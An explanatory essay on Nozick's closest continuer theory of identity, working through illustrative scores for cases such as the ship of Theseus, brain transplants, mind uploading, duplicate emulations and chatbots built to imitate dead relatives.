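# Nozick's closest continuer theory and the identity of uploads, copies and AI model versions

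## What does the closest continuer theory say?

The closest continuer theory is an account of what makes something that exists now the same thing as something that existed earlier. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1981) proposed it in *Philosophical Explanations* for things in general, including ships and clubs, though it is best known as a theory of persons. In brief, a later thing is the same thing as an earlier one if it grew out of the earlier one, is close enough to it, and is closer to it than anything else that exists at the later time. The last condition is unusual because it means that whether you still exist tomorrow can depend on what else exists tomorrow.

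The theory answers the persistence question, which is what makes someone at one time and someone at another one individual rather than two. For example, when you find yourself in an old school photograph, what makes you that child and not the one standing next to her? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates this from the question of what sort of person someone is. When people say that a soldier came home a different person, they mean a different sort of person, and they assume that the same individual went away and came back.

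Exact likeness does not settle that. In *Metaphysics I*, a chapter on Nozick, Lacey (2001) recalls that Leibniz made fun of a gentleman who searched a garden for two identical leaves, and suggests that the gentleman would do better today with ball-bearings. Two ball-bearings can match in everything except location and still be two objects. We suppose that the child in the photograph and the adult holding it are the same person, though they differ in almost every respect.

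Most philosophers who have written about personal identity over time since the early twentieth century think it depends on the mind, so that you are whoever inherits your memories, beliefs and character. Others think it depends on the living body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Nozick with a smaller group who try to combine the two views.

### Growing out of, close enough, closer than the rest

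For Nozick, a later thing is a continuer of an earlier thing only if its properties grew out of the earlier thing's properties and causally depend on them. He imagines that, as you die, molecules elsewhere in the universe happen to come together in exactly the configuration of your brain, inside a similar but healthier body. The resulting person has your plans and what look like your memories. On Nozick's view this person is not you, and is not even a weak candidate, because none of their properties came from yours. By contrast, someone whose character changes drastically after an injury still meets the causal condition, because the person afterwards grew out of the person before.

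A continuer does not need to exist without interruption. Nozick imagines a world in which everything flickers out of existence every other instant. He would still count its objects as lasting, because nothing in that world would have better continuity. Similarly, if a repairer takes a watch completely apart and puts it back together, the customer gets back the same watch she brought in, even though it did not exist while it was in pieces.

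A continuer must also meet a threshold of closeness, even when it has no competitors. If a fire leaves only one plank of a ship, that plank may be the ship's closest continuer, but it is not a ship. In Nozick's view, both the threshold and the respects in which closeness counts depend on the kind of thing in question.

If two continuers exist at the same time and are equally close, neither is closest, so on the theory neither is the original. Nozick's example is the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, and nobody thinks that changing one plank makes it a new ship. Eventually every plank is new. But someone has kept all the old planks and fits them together again in their old arrangement, so there are now two ships. One has the unbroken history and the other has the original parts, so if history and parts count equally, the ships tie and neither is the ship of Theseus.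 If only one of them had existed, it would have been the ship of Theseus.

Nozick allows for another diagnosis, on which the candidates are not exactly tied and our concept of a ship is too imprecise to rank them. We may then have to decide how to make the concept more precise. Noonan (2003), whose *Personal Identity* ends with a chapter against Nozick's theory, thinks that most people would choose the continuously repaired ship if pressed, which would mean that they give more weight to history. Nozick makes the fairly modest claim that people's responses to the puzzle fit his theory and so support it, at least as part of a psychological explanation of those responses. That seems about right, because how people sort ships is good evidence about the concept they use, but weaker evidence about anything deeper.

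Nozick's other main example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. One member, Hans Reichenbach, really did go to Istanbul, but Nozick invented the rest of the story, which Noonan retells in full. In the story, three of the twenty members reach Istanbul and keep meeting through the war. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead, and they proclaim that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others had reached America and had been meeting and discussing philosophy there. The three happily admit that they were mistaken, and that they are the Istanbul offshoot of the Vienna Circle, which is in America.

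The proclamation of 1943 was false because of nine people on another continent, not because of anything that happened in Istanbul. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, Bernard Williams took Nozick to mean the story as a direct counterexample to the principle that whether x and y are the same thing depends only on facts about x and y. Williams, a philosopher who defended the principle, thought the counterexample weak.

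### Filling in the measure

The group of nine in America presumably counts as closer than the group of three in Istanbul because it contains more of the old Circle. But the three conditions include no such rule, and someone who cared more about where the Circle's best work went on might choose the Istanbul group. Nozick calls his view a schema and acknowledges that it does not by itself tell us which dimensions make for closeness or how to weigh them.

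A made-up scoring shows what it takes to fill in the blanks for persons. Nozick gives no numbers, and these are only an illustration. Suppose that two dimensions count, mental continuity and bodily continuity, each running from 0 to 1, and that the mind gets a share of 0.7 and the body a share of 0.3:

closeness = 0.7 × mental continuity + 0.3 × bodily continuity

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. Someone who goes to bed and gets up the next morning has 1 on both dimensions and scores 1.0. In one of Nozick's harder cases, you are dying after a heart attack, and surgeons move your healthy brain into another body, perhaps one cloned from yours. Your old body dies, and the person in the new one carries on with your plans, work and friendships. Mental continuity is 1. Only the brain has been physically kept, so we can set bodily continuity at 0.3. The total is 0.7 + 0.09 = 0.79, which is above the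 threshold, and there is no rival, so you have survived, as Nozick also concludes.

Different shares can change the result. With equal shares of 0.5, the transplant patient scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and narrowly survives. If the body gets 0.7 and the mind 0.3, the score falls to 0.51 and the patient does not survive. All three sets of shares are consistent with Nozick's conditions as he states them. The threshold matters as much as the shares, and it cannot be the same for everything. With equal shares for history and parts, each ship in the Theseus puzzle scores 0.5. Since Nozick says that either ship on its own would have been the original, the threshold for ships can be no higher than 0.5.

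Some results hold for every set of shares, so the theory isn't quite a way of writing down whatever one already thought. The chance duplicate never gets a score, because it is not a continuer. A continuer that trails some rival on every dimension can't be the original, and two continuers that match on every dimension always tie. The shares matter when one candidate is ahead in one respect and behind in another, as in most of the interesting cases.

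### Who chooses the shares?

The people who use the word "ship" choose which kinds of likeness matter to a ship's identity, but on Nozick's account persons partly choose for themselves. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, argues that one can't understand the theory of personal identity without this part of it. For Nozick, a self comes into existence when a thought refers to itself from the inside, as "I", and gathers other thoughts and experiences around it as belonging to the same owner. What it gathers depends on which kinds of likeness it treats as important. So a person's own weighting of mind, body and anything else helps determine which later person is them. People can add or drop dimensions and change their weights throughout life, and no two people need the same measure. Cooper notes that the shared concept of a person limits these choices, so a self can't, for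 example, define itself as a number.

Cooper extends this freedom to the threshold, in reply to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a long series of cases in which the resulting person has slightly fewer of his cells and traits each time, and slightly more of Greta Garbo's. He thought it irrational to care fully about everyone up to some point in the series and then care less about the next person, who differs by a few cells and perhaps a new wish to be alone. Cooper answers that there is no general cut-off, but that each individual may draw one. This explains who draws the line, but does less to answer Parfit's complaint that any sharp line in such a gradual series makes no sense.

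This is in some tension with what Nozick says about ships. He writes that we may settle by decision which ship is the original, but that we are not willing to think our own identity can be settled this way. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette 2008) explains how Nozick hoped to resolve this tension. On his account, choosing what matters to you is not arbitrary if the choice adopts a general principle that also covers and justifies that choice itself. The choice then works rather like a legal precedent, as a tentative commitment for later choices.

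Barrette thinks this subjective measure lets people count as surviving too many changes. He imagines a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can get valid passports for his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. Because he can't lie, he truly becomes a Nazi, losing his old loyalties and his old measure of who he is. By his new measure he may well count as the same person, and so, it seems, would anyone after any change. Barrette wants to add a condition, drawn from Nozick's own theory of value, that a radical change preserves the person to the extent that the change is valuable. *Extended Identity and Forensic Personhood*, a more recent paper in the journal Philosophical Inquiries, also treats the subjective measure as a longstanding problem. It proposes that a person's mind and identity can extend into the world outside the head, which is supposed to rule out absurd identifications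 while still letting people shape their own identities. Both proposals give people less say over their own identity than Nozick did.

Coburn (1985) raises a different difficulty in a footnote to *Personal Identity Revisited* (Canadian Journal of Philosophy). Coburn imagines two close enough continuers of a man called George, one here and one elsewhere in the galaxy, who use different measures of closeness. Each is George by their own measure, but by the distant person's measure the one here isn't. Coburn concludes that there would presumably be no fact of the matter about which of them is George.

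The scoring makes it easy to build such a pair. One continuer could have all of George's mind and little of his body (1 and 0.3), and the other all of his body and little of his mind (0.3 and 1). If the first gives the mind a share of 0.7, it scores 0.79 for itself and 0.51 for its rival. If the second gives the body a share of 0.7, it also scores 0.79 for itself and 0.51 for its rival. With a threshold of 0.6, each concludes that it alone is George.

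A defender could settle the dispute by saying that only the measure George held before any of this happened counts. But if people may revise their measure throughout life, their later selves help determine who they are, and it is hard to see why they should lose that role when a second continuer appears. The objection looks sound to that extent, though it applies only to persons, since ships don't hold views about what matters in a ship. In another footnote, Coburn wonders whether Nozick's hesitation over one of his own cases is evidence that vagueness in his measure kept him from being a determinate person.

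### Looking backwards, and following a thing through time

For a later thing to be the same as an earlier one, Nozick requires that it be the earlier thing's closest continuer and that the earlier thing be its closest predecessor. The second condition is needed for cases such as mergers. Suppose a chess club with eight members merges into one with eighty. The merged club is the small club's closest continuer, but it continues the large club more closely, so its closest predecessor is the large club. Most people would say that the large club took in some new members.

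Noonan applies the condition to a case that Williams made famous. A machine wipes A's mind and copies B's mind into A's body, leaving B untouched. The person who now has A's body is A's only continuer. But that person continues B more closely, by 0.7 to 0.3 on the first scoring, so A is not their closest predecessor and has ceased to exist. B has a perfect continuer in B's own body, so the person in A's body is not B either, but someone new.

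Noonan then supposes that the same new psychology appears in A's body without being copied from B. B is now no predecessor, A is the closest one, and A can survive under the theory. Noonan finds it absurd that A's survival should depend on whether the new mind came from an outside source. The two cases differ only if bodily continuity alone can be enough for survival. With a threshold of 0.6, A's body scores only 0.3 by itself, so A is gone in both. But Nozick needs bodily continuity to be enough, because he wanted to honour the intuition that A is still there, with a ruined mind.

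Identity is transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The closest continuer and closest predecessor relations are not. Suppose a school splits into a north and a south campus in 1950. Just after the split, north scores 0.9 for closeness to the undivided school and south scores 0.8. North then gradually changes its teaching, while south hardly changes. In 2000 the north campus is still the closest continuer of the north campus of 1950, which was the closest continuer of the undivided school. But measured directly against the undivided school, north now scores 0.65 and south 0.75, so the north campus of 2000 is not the undivided school's closest continuer.

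Nozick describes four ways to trace a thing through time, which we can use to say what the school is over those fifty years. They give different answers if the north campus instead shuts in 1960 and leaves nothing behind, while the south campus stays open.

1. The step-by-step rule goes from each stage to the closest continuer of the stage just before it. The school was the north campus, and it ended in 1960.
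2. The backtracking rule is the same until the trail gives out. It then returns to the most recent stage that still has a close enough continuer, and jumps. The school was the north campus until 1960 and the south campus from then on.
3. A variant backtracks in the same way but removes the jump by redrawing the years in between. The school had been the south campus ever since the split, whatever people thought in 1955.
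4. The compare-with-original rule measures every later stage directly against the first. The school moves south in 1960. If the north campus had stayed open and drifted, the school would have moved south anyway by 2000, over the heads of everyone still teaching in the north.

Nozick concedes that the rule of comparing candidates with the original can make a thing's identity switch back and forth between them. He doesn't think a better definition would remove such problems, because any idea of a lasting thing groups together stages that differ. Requiring the stages to be exactly alike would leave only instants, while putting everything into one group would tell us nothing. He calls his theory "the best Parmenides can do in an almost Heraclitean world", referring to the Greek philosophers who respectively denied change and saw it everywhere.

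The step-by-step and compare-with-original rules can give different answers even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a person keeps the same body throughout, but their mind in each decade carries over only 0.8 of the mind of the decade before. Every step scores 0.56 for mind plus 0.3 for body, or 0.86, so by the step-by-step rule the person survives for as long as this pattern continues. If the losses compound, mental continuity with the first stage falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 over four decades, and closeness to it falls to 0.86, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.59. By the compare-with-original rule, with the threshold at 0.6, the original person is gone after four decades, though no single decade's change was unusual. With equal shares for mind and body, this takes eight decades.

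## Would you survive as an upload, or as a chatbot trained on your words?

In Nozick's next case, unlike the brain transplant, you lose your brain too. As you are dying, a process moves the patterns in your brain into a blank brain in another body, perhaps a clone of yours, and removes them from the old brain as it goes. Your old body then dies. Nozick thinks the person in the new body could still be you. He specifies an analogue process because it gives more continuity than sending digital data, or at least the impression of more.

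He also discusses beaming, a form of travel in some science fiction. A machine takes a full description of the traveller's body, transmits it, and rebuilds the body at the destination out of different molecules. Nozick observes that readers and television audiences calmly accept this as travel rather than as a killing followed by the manufacture of a lookalike. Philosophers are more divided. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reports a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death, while among those who favoured a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% death.

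The scoring example from the previous section reproduces this split. The traveller keeps all of their mind and none of their molecules. Survival requires a score of at least 0.6, so they survive with shares of 0.7 for mind and 0.3 for body, which give 0.70, but not with equal shares, which give 0.50. The traveller arguably deserves some credit for body, since the new body got its build and chemistry from the old one through the description. With equal shares, a bodily score of just 0.2 would raise their total to 0.6.

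Nozick is unsure whether it matters how the original comes to an end, and he leaves the question unresolved. Suppose technicians beam your description somewhere, intending only to make a duplicate, and meanwhile someone shoots you. Nozick feels that an accidental death may not be enough for you to continue as the duplicate. But he also imagines a beamer that can either dissolve the traveller or leave them intact. If dissolving people were far more expensive, travellers might choose the cheaper setting and arrange to die in some other way.

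Nozick's conditions, as he states them, don't mention how the original ended. If you are dead when the duplicate appears, the duplicate has no rival and scores the same 0.70 whether the machine killed you or a gunman did. Anyone who shares his doubt would have to add something to the measure, such as a dimension for whether the ending was part of the process.

The doubt matters in practice because present methods of mapping a brain in full detail start after death. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers chemically fix the brain and cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick. If you died of cancer and someone later scanned your preserved brain, your death would have had nothing to do with the upload. The delay would not count against your survival, just as it does not count against the survival of Nozick's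 dismantled watch.

### All at once, or 1% a month

In one version of destructive upload that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. If the model is perfect, mental continuity is 1 and bodily continuity is 0. With the standard shares, you score 0.70 and survive, but with equal shares you score 0.50 and don't. A perfect destructive upload's score always equals the mind's share, so your survival depends only on whether that share reaches the threshold.

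A score of 1 for the mind assumes the upload is conscious. If only living tissue can be conscious, the upload may carry on very little of your mind, or none. Chalmers thinks the upload would be conscious. He asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness either vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, fades while they sincerely insist that nothing is different, or stays. Chalmers finds the last by far the most plausible, though he grants that the others are logically possible.

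Chalmers uses a similar process to argue about identity. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job, so he is fully uploaded after 100 months. To keep the scoring simple, we can suppose that the rest of his body is replaced at the same rate.

| | Mind 0.7, body 0.3 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive upload, against the original | 0.70, survives | 0.50, does not |
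| Each 1% step, against the stage before | 0.997, survives | 0.995, survives |
| Finished gradual upload, against the original | 0.70, survives | 0.50, does not |

With the standard shares, the two methods give the same result. With equal shares, Dave survives each month by a wide margin, so under the step-by-step rule he survives the whole process. Under the compare-with-original rule, he survives through month 80, when he scores exactly 0.60, but not through month 81. The finished upload scores 0.50 against the original Dave, the same as if surgeons had done everything in an afternoon. Someone who would accept the gradual upload but refuse the destructive one is therefore relying on the step-by-step rule.

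They could try to avoid this by giving some weight to unbroken history, as Nozick does for ships. The gradual upload would then score better than the destructive one even when each is compared directly with the original. But a history is unbroken only if each stage connects to the one before, so the measure would then include the step-by-step rule.

Chalmers's argument follows the same steps. Dave after one month is still Dave, each later Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before, and identity is transitive, so the finished upload is Dave. One could object that replacing some particular 1% of his brain ended him. But we can rerun the argument with smaller pieces, until the objector has to say that replacing a single neuron can in effect kill a person. One could also say that survival comes in degrees and Dave slowly dies, but Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter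 in our brains might then be slowly killing us too.

The compare-with-original rule can also lead to a contradiction here. With equal shares, the finished upload scores 0.90 against the Dave of month 80, because it keeps the 80% of him that was already silicon. The rule then implies that the original Dave is the Dave of month 80, and that the Dave of month 80 is the finished upload, but that the original Dave is not the finished upload. It avoids this contradiction only if there is a special reason to treat one stage as the starting point. That seems a good reason to prefer the step-by-step rule for gradual uploads.

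Chalmers argues that Dave survives 100 months of replacement, then imagines the process taking hours, minutes, seconds and finally an instant. He finds it hard to see where survival would stop. Still, he is confident only that gradual uploading is the safest method, and reasonably confident that people would survive it. He leans towards thinking they would also survive an instant destructive upload, but says he would hesitate before having one. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are vital to passing identity along.

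The step-by-step rule makes that reply precise but also exposes a weakness in it. With equal shares and a threshold of 0.6, a single step can replace up to 80% of the body. If surgeons replace half of Dave's body on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, each step scores 0.75 and he survives, but if they replace all of it on Monday, he scores 0.50 and dies. The rule doesn't specify how long the half-silicon Dave has to last, so a pause of one second might save his life, which is hard to believe.

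Wiley and Koene (2016) make a similar objection in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. They assume that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and describe an intermediate procedure in which artificial neurons sit beside the real ones and all take over at once when a switch is flipped. This procedure differs from scan-and-copy mainly in the distance between the old and new neurons. Even inside the brain, each artificial neuron sits some tens of microns from the one it replaces, and over billions of neurons those gaps add up to hundreds of kilometres or more, so they argue that a few metres across an operating room shouldn't matter. The procedure differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even a gradual replacement lasting 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Wiley and Koene think any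 cutoff in distance or speed would be arbitrary, and they find a gradual blend of old and new identities no better.

One might object that small differences can add up to a large one, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. Wiley and Koene answer that everybody agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but whether the two kinds of upload differ in identity is the very point in dispute.

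For Nozick, an identical end product isn't enough, as the chance duplicate shows. But both kinds of upload grow out of the original person, so he would need a reason to think that one preserves more of the person than the other. The Monday and Tuesday case suggests that the step-by-step rule doesn't supply a good one. Wiley and Koene therefore seem to be right that the two procedures are equivalent, but this doesn't show that anyone survives them. Someone who gives the body half the weight could accept the equivalence and refuse both procedures.

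Nozick didn't write about uploads in these cases, but Brown's master's thesis at Massey University, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (2024), explicitly applies his theory to them. Brown concludes that we might survive both gradual and destructive uploading if a computer can have our kind of conscious experience. Brown argues that identity depends on a basket of connections, including psychological, biological and spatiotemporal ones, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Whoever has the most items from the basket is you. A destructive upload has fewer items than a gradual one, which Brown thinks explains why people are less sure about it.

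The successor with the most items is the closest continuer, but it may still not be close enough. If the three connections that Brown names had equal weight, a destructive upload that kept only the psychological one would score about 0.33. Brown requires the successor to be "sufficiently linked" to the original, so the optimistic verdict needs either a large weight for the psychological connection or a low threshold. Brown doesn't argue in the thesis for a particular value of either. Brown also expects uploaded people to improve their own minds bit by bit without losing their identity, as infants do when they grow up, which is the step-by-step rule applied to the mind.

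No one faces these choices now. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress towards whole-brain emulation only in small organisms. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a September response to viral videos of simulated fly brains, Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

### What does a persona bot carry over?

Chatbots that talk like a particular dead person already exist. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used one for at least a month, most of them to talk to a parent or grandparent. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and typed in memories and the person's favourite phrases. Some also used voice recordings. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Another left out anything about her grandmother that she considered private. When a bot sounded wrong, users often corrected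 it. One told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

A developer can make this kind of bot without new training by giving an existing model the material as input. The developer can also fine-tune a model on the material, which changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

Such a bot is made from a person's records, but the difference between growing out of the records and growing out of the person is smaller than it sounds, because a beamed traveller also comes from a record. Suppose your grandfather ended every phone call with the same joke, and the bot now makes it because you told it about the joke. The joke causally depends on him, through your memory. But if the bot describes his first day at school without having been told about it, the description comes from what the model learned from other people's writing. Even if the description happens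 to be right, it is a small version of the chance duplicate, because it doesn't causally depend on what happened to him that day.

Zanichelli and colleagues make much the same distinction using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains far too little information to determine what its writer's brain was like.

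With better records, a reconstruction could come closer to the original person. Chalmers speculates that a superintelligent AI might use brain scans, video, writings and other people's testimony to rebuild something close to a working equivalent of a dead person's brain. He adds that people who accept a closest continuer theory might count this as survival if the original is gone. On Nozick's definitions, then, the problem with today's persona bots is that they preserve so little of the person, not that they are built from records.

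Suppose that a bot has a mental continuity of 0.3, which may be generous. It has no bodily continuity, so it scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, far below the threshold of 0.6. It may well be the dead person's closest continuer, since nothing else is left that talks as they did, but like the last plank of the burnt ship, it isn't close enough to be the original. Even if only mental continuity counted, the bot would score just 0.3. With the standard shares, it would need a mental continuity of about 0.86 to be the person. If mind and body had equal shares, even perfect mental continuity would give it only 0.5, which is still below the threshold.

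### Measuring the likeness

Researchers have measured how well a model can answer questions as a particular person would, though nobody has measured mental continuity. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using a newer model. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and views, then filled in surveys. The researchers gave this material to a model, told it to imitate the person, and tested it on General Social Survey questions whose answers they had held back.

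| Source of the answers | Matched the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given age, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Someone who knew nothing about you could score 59.3% by always giving the most common answer, so a score of 72.8% doesn't mean a mental continuity of 0.73. The interview closed half of the gap between the 59.3% baseline and your own consistency, and adding surveys closed about two thirds of it. The model had real information about individuals, and its fullest version agreed more often with the person than with a simulation of nobody in particular. But this information didn't help to predict what people did in economic games for real money. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in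 ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten, so the model also relied on its general knowledge of people.

Other tests have gone less well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that rich personal data gave no significant gain in accuracy over demographic facts alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores from people's writing, and found that they often had low average errors simply because they predicted scores close to the typical ones.

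A survey is also a narrow test of whether something is like you. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes a broader framework for testing personality clones. It separates three questions that people confuse: whether a clone behaves like a particular person, whether it could pass for human, and whether it has a life of its own in which events have lasting consequences for it. For example, a chatbot with a fictional personality can pass for human without resembling any particular person.

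Brunet breaks a person's observable identity into six parts: the machinery that produces behaviour, dispositions, memory, the way experience changes the person, the current situation, and events with lasting consequences. The proposed experiments would weaken these parts separately and in combination, and have strangers, colleagues and intimates try to detect the clone over periods from ten minutes to six months. The score is

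indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × judge's accuracy − 1|

so a clone scores 1 if judges do no better than a coin toss, and 0.5 if they are right 75% of the time. Brunet knows of no study that has had judges talk to a clone for weeks or months, which is where the differences would be most likely to show.

Over long periods, Brunet expects a clone to have the same range of possible responses to a situation as the original person would, with the same likelihoods. It doesn't have to do what the original did, since the original might easily have done something else. Brunet calls this standard climate fidelity, by analogy with predicting the climate rather than the weather on a given day. It is a sensible correction to any measure of closeness, because people who survive also change. But the test deliberately considers only outward behavior, so even the chance duplicate could get a perfect score.

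### Comfort is a different question

Li and Lan ask how bots of the dead affect the people who use them, and set aside whether a bot can replicate the dead. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. After talking to the bot she felt forgiven, though she said, "I know it is not real". Another described her bot as a crutch. A man who had made a bot of a friend was afraid of getting attached and being hurt again. Some users' real memories began to blur with new ones they had made with the bot. Li and Lan call for clinical research on the long-term effects.

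None of these benefits or harms depends on the bot being the dead person. One user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) compared using such bots to talking at a grave, where mourners imagine the replies. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* lists whether a bot can continue a relationship as a separate debate.

A more comforting bot can be a less close continuer of the dead person. Many of the people Li and Lan interviewed built an idealised figure and played down the dead person's faults. A bot that kept the faults would have greater mental continuity with that person, but might be much harder to talk to.

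## What happens when there are several copies, or the original survives?

A future brain scan might leave the original person unharmed. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which technicians measure you precisely and build an exact duplicate of your body, including the brain. The duplicate has your goals and seems to remember your life. Nozick thinks you carry on as before and the duplicate is someone else, because you are still your own closest continuer.

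The same goes for an upload. If you walk away from the scanner unharmed, you score 1.0 and the upload scores 0.70, so the upload is not you, though it would have been you if the scan had killed you. The exact shares don't matter as long as the body counts for something. Even if the mind's share were 0.99, you would still score higher, at 1.0 to the upload's 0.99. But if only the mind counted, you and the upload would tie at 1.0, and a harmless scan would end your existence. People who think identity depends on the mind therefore have a strong reason to give the body or unbroken history a small share.

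Nozick is less sure about a closer contest. Suppose that either half of your brain can support your whole psychology. If surgeons move one half into a new body and the rest of you dies, he thinks you survive in the new body. If they remove that half and it stops working, you survive in your old body. But suppose they transplant it and the rest of you lives on too. If we set bodily continuity at 0.85 for the old body and 0.15 for the new one, the totals are 0.955 and 0.745. The old body wins, but Nozick hesitates to accept this because the new one is so close. He considers a stricter rule, on which a continuer must beat its rivals decisively.

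If a continuer needed a lead of at least 0.25 to be you, neither of these two people would be you, while the unharmed original would still qualify because it leads the upload by 0.30. But if the mind's share were 0.9, the same rule would make the harmless scan fatal again, because the original would lead by only 0.10.

### Two emulations from one scan

Suppose that the scan destroys your brain and technicians start two identical emulations at the same moment. Each scores 0.70, which is above the threshold of 0.6, but they tie, so neither is you. If the technicians had started only one of them, it would have been you. Nozick didn't discuss emulations, but this follows from his definitions.

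A tiny difference in timing changes the result. If one emulation starts a second before the other, it is you during that second because it has no rival. Under the step-by-step rule, it remains you when the other starts, because it is the closest continuer of the emulation that was you a moment earlier. Under the compare-with-original rule, you move to the second emulation, which is slightly closer to the original because it has not yet had new experiences. That rule also lets you exist again after a tie, if the technicians delete one emulation a year later and leave the other without a rival.

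The compare-with-original rule can even displace a living person. In the earlier example, where someone's mind carries over 0.8 from each decade to the next, their closeness to the first stage falls to 0.66 after three decades. An upload started at that point from a scan made at the beginning scores 0.70, so it takes over the person's identity even though they are still alive and have done nothing unusual. The step-by-step rule avoids this, but under it a head start of one second can determine who survives.

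### The original who lingers

The original may also survive only briefly. In Nozick's example, surgeons transplant half of an ill person's brain into a new body, and the old body survives for another hour, two days or two weeks. If the old body had died at once, the person would have survived in the new one. But while the old body is alive, it is the closer continuer, so by the step-by-step rule the person dies with it. Nozick thinks it unfair for someone to be "doomed by an echo of his former self".

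Nozick's own judgment depends on how long the overlap lasts. If the old body lingers for a minute, the duplicate can still be the original person. If it lingers for three years, the original person remains in the old body and dies with it, and the duplicate does not then become that person. The scores can't account for this difference, because an unharmed original scores 1.0 and an upload 0.70 in both the first minute and the third year.

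Nozick therefore tries a longer view, which compares the person before the operation with the person in the new body after the old one has died. If the overlap is short compared with these two periods, both can belong to one person, who doesn't exist during the overlap, rather like the watch while it was in pieces. This fits his judgments about ordinary human lives, but it has strange results for uploads. A three-year overlap with an upload that ran for a thousand years would be proportionally about as short as a two-week overlap with one that ran for thirteen years. Whether you survived the death of your body would also depend on how long the upload ran afterwards, so someone who switched it off the following week could make it true that you had died with your body.

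The gap also makes it hard to say who is to blame for what happens during the overlap. Suppose the new-body person commits a crime in those two weeks, expecting nobody to catch them until afterward. They might reason that by then they will be the original person, who didn't exist at the time of the crime, and that it is unjust to punish people for what they didn't do. Nozick thinks we may surely punish them anyway.

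The old-body person's acts are harder to judge. Suppose this person murders a political candidate so that the new-body person will win the election. If the original planned this before the operation, Nozick thinks we may punish the new-body person. The case is less clear if the old-body person first had the idea during the overlap, or if the original expected to die with the old body, regarded the new-body person as an impostor, and planned the murder so that the impostor would take the blame. Nozick admits that a "morass of difficulties" faces the view that one person can skip the overlap.

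### Should your fears depend on a stranger's death?

In each of these cases, whether two stages belong to the same person depends partly on a third party. This violates what Noonan calls the only-x-and-y principle, which says that whether x is y depends only on facts about x and y. Nozick argued against this principle with his Vienna Circle story.

Nozick recounts how Bernard Williams used the principle. Someone enters a machine, vanishes, and appears in another machine ten feet to the left. If a third machine, ten feet to the right, had produced an identical person at the same moment, neither person would have been the traveller. But the person on the left would have been just the same in every respect that concerns only them and the traveller. So, by the principle, if they aren't the traveller when there are two arrivals, they aren't when they arrive alone either. On this argument, the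 mere possibility of a second arrival shows that nobody travels this way. Nozick agrees that neither of two arrivals would be the traveller, but he thinks a single one could be, so he rejects the principle.

In his 1982 review of Nozick's book, Williams asked how my reason to fear what happens to some future person could depend on whether someone else, who would have had a better claim to be me, had been killed. Suppose you learn that an upload made from you will be in agony next week, and that the agony will feel exactly the same to the upload whether or not you are still alive. On Nozick's theory, if you are alive then, the upload is someone else, and you can feel pity rather than dread. But if a gunman kills you before then, the upload may well be you, and the agony yours.

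In a letter to The New York Review of Books, David Gordon objected that Williams had ignored Nozick's pages on this subject and had begged the question by assuming that identity doesn't depend on who else is around. Williams replied that in those pages Nozick mostly explains why we should care about a closest continuer, given that it is the best we can have, and not why people are convinced that a closest continuer may not be enough. He thought this conviction was part of everyday life and not just a rival philosopher's theory, though he repeated that Nozick's theory "could be correct". Williams seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because although a theory may overrule a common conviction, its defenders should then give some explanation of why people hold it.

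Noonan tries to keep the principle and still explain the cases that seem to count against it. On his account, every strong enough line of continuity is the history of some person, whatever happens elsewhere. Similarly, the two ships of Theseus are two ships that shared their planks and history until the repairs began, and the only dispute is over which one should be called "the ship of Theseus". In the Vienna Circle case, he likewise holds that the philosophers in Istanbul were wrong only in claiming a title that turned out to belong to others.

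He adds that Nozick's description of the Circle has an odd consequence. If the group in America exists, a new thing, the Istanbul offshoot, came into being in Istanbul or on the way there. If the Americans had died, no new thing would have come into being, though every event in Istanbul would have been the same. *Fission, Fusion and Intrinsic Facts* (2005) argues that the fundamental flaw in closest continuer theories is that they connect the existence of separate things in this general way without explaining the connection. How serious this is depends on wider questions about what exists, so the paper offers no single objection that works against every such theory.

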